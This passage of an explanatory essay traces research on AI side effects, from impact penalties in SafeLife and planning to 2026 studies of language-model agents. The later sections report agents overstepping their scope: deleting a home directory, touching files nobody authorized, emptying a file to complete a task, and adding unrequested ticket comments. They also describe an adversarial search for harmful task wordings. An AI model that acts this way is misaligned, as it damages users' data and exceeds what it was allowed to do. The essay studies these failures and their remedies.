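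| Task | Side effects compared with the standard agent | Reward compared with the standard agent | Simple penalty for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, few green patterns (append-still-easy) | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Adding cells, more green patterns (append-still) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Adding cells while new ones appear at random (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
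| Removing red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |

Append-spawn is the only one of the four tasks in which the board keeps changing by itself. The agent wandered erratically there under the simple penalty, while attainable utility preservation improved on the standard agent in both respects. This supports the 2016 warning about penalizing distance from the starting state. On the other boards, a green cell normally changed only if the agent disturbed it, so a penalty for change closely matched the hidden safety score. This is why the simple penalty was better at avoiding side effects in prune-still-easy, and it might also do better in a real room where nobody else is moving anything.

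Turner and colleagues expected additional auxiliary functions to help, as they had in the grid worlds, but using four or eight gave results they could not fully explain. When they made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same boards used for training, so those results don't show how the method would handle an unfamiliar board.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because agents in open-ended settings cannot observe the whole state. SafeLife is a partial counterexample, since its boards have billions of possible states and some boards change at random. But it is still a grid, and the agent could see a 625-cell window around itself, most of a standard 676-cell test board. An office robot sees a much smaller share of what it might affect.

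### Externalities and other agents

The 2016 paper's multi-agent proposals start from the idea of externalities. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and that ideally it should understand the interests of everyone it affects. They also proposed training an agent to act so that an observer could easily infer its goal, reasoning that actions with many side effects would make the goal harder to identify.

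One can read λ in attainable utility preservation as a tax on impact, but economics had no unit for measuring the impact of a robot in an office. Krakovna and colleagues built their measure of impact from reachability and cite no economists. The word "externality" helped explain why side effects matter but contributed little to the methods.

These methods also omit an important part of the economic idea of an externality, which is that the harm falls on someone else. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself can still achieve. A robot that can open every door electronically might lock its colleagues out of a room without losing any options, and so receive no penalty.

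Klassen and others came closer to externalities in their 2022 work on planning. Besides counting changed facts, they defined side effects by their consequences for other agents, such as whether those agents could still reach their goals. They then translated the new objectives into ordinary planning problems with action costs, which existing planners could solve.

Suppose, for example, that such a translation assigns a penalty of 1 to each action and 10 to each unwanted change that remains at the end. Pushing the box through the vase takes one action and leaves one unwanted change, for a total penalty of 11. The detour takes two actions, for a total of 2. A planner that minimizes the total penalty chooses the detour without any special rule about vases, although its domain has to include the vase.

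Among the later methods, this is the clearest example of adapting existing research, since planning researchers already had almost all the techniques it needed. The objective was new, and the lack of one like it had kept planners from avoiding side effects. A cost-minimizing planner could have found the detour much earlier if someone had specified which changes to count.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

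Agents built on large language models can now edit files, send email and run commands on a person's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of such agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. In the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44 per cent involved overwriting or altering files, 39 per cent deleting them and 17 per cent leaking secrets. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent were at least partly unrecoverable.

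Many of these reports did not describe side effects in the 2016 sense. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" stands for that directory on the command line. The agent wrongly predicted what the command would do; it was not indifferent to the damage. Other reports involved attackers. The closest match is a group of 50 reports in which the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. People tend to post about agents only when something has gone wrong, so the collection cannot show how often things go wrong.

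*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a better estimate for office work. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user authorized. A program replays everything the agent changed and flags anything outside the list, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user asked only for a reply to a customer.

Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized change. However, this includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. On the remaining tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is the fairer comparison with the robot that delivers its box and breaks a vase. Success at the task was also a poor guide to caution. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each satisfied the user's goal in about 88 per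 cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for the 2016 problem. It tested coding agents in 500 scenarios, over about 7,500 trials. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. Each scenario has two versions, identical except that one states what the agent may touch. The coding agent Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when given this statement, compared with a rate of 17.1 per cent without it.

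That difference almost directly measures the condition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The agent behaved well when someone had specified the limits, and less well when it had to infer them. It still inferred them correctly most of the time, which the learning systems of 2016 could not have done. The surrounding software also made a large difference. One product that asks before continuing had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products.

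*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in command-line tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text twice if run again. An agent can achieve this by emptying the second file, which nobody asked it to do. Four advanced agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks on average, and in 58.2 per cent of all cases they completed the task and also caused the harm.

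Chen and colleagues searched for small changes to the wording of each task that would make a weaker agent do something harmful, kept the cases where they succeeded, and selected the best 150 of 1,046. Because of this selection, the figure doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, but it does show that stronger models often make the same mistakes as the weaker agent. Human reviewers judged 84 per cent of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid tests.

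### The ancestors these studies name

These studies measure something very close to the 2016 problem, but they mostly credit other work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* names AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents that checks for unexpected modifications, as its closest predecessor. Chen and colleagues built on AutoElicit, a 2026 method for finding harmless instructions that lead agents to do harm. Neither paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or any of the impact penalties.

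Qu and colleagues connect their work to alignment research on specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, which they treat as a separate problem from side effects. They took their method from mutation testing in software engineering, in which people make small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Similarly, they varied scenarios written by experts and kept only those in which a scripted cautious agent set off fewer alarms than a reckless one.

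This probably shows that side effects are a natural problem for anyone who builds agents, and that later researchers didn't need the 2016 paper to find it. That doesn't make the problem old, because by 2026 people could observe agents deleting files. Since researchers can find the same problem independently, a lack of citations is weak evidence that two groups are studying different problems. This also applies to earlier fields that seem unconnected to the 2016 paper.

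Their remedies mostly avoid measuring impact. In one test with the office benchmark, instructions to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but the models' task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues instead built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system, and the user faced fewer interruptions.

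Krakovna and colleagues penalized irreversible changes, whereas this filesystem lets many changes be undone that would otherwise be permanent. Snapshots and staged changes work well for files, and they protect even a document that nobody thought to list. They can't repair a broken vase or retrieve a password that an agent has already sent to someone else.
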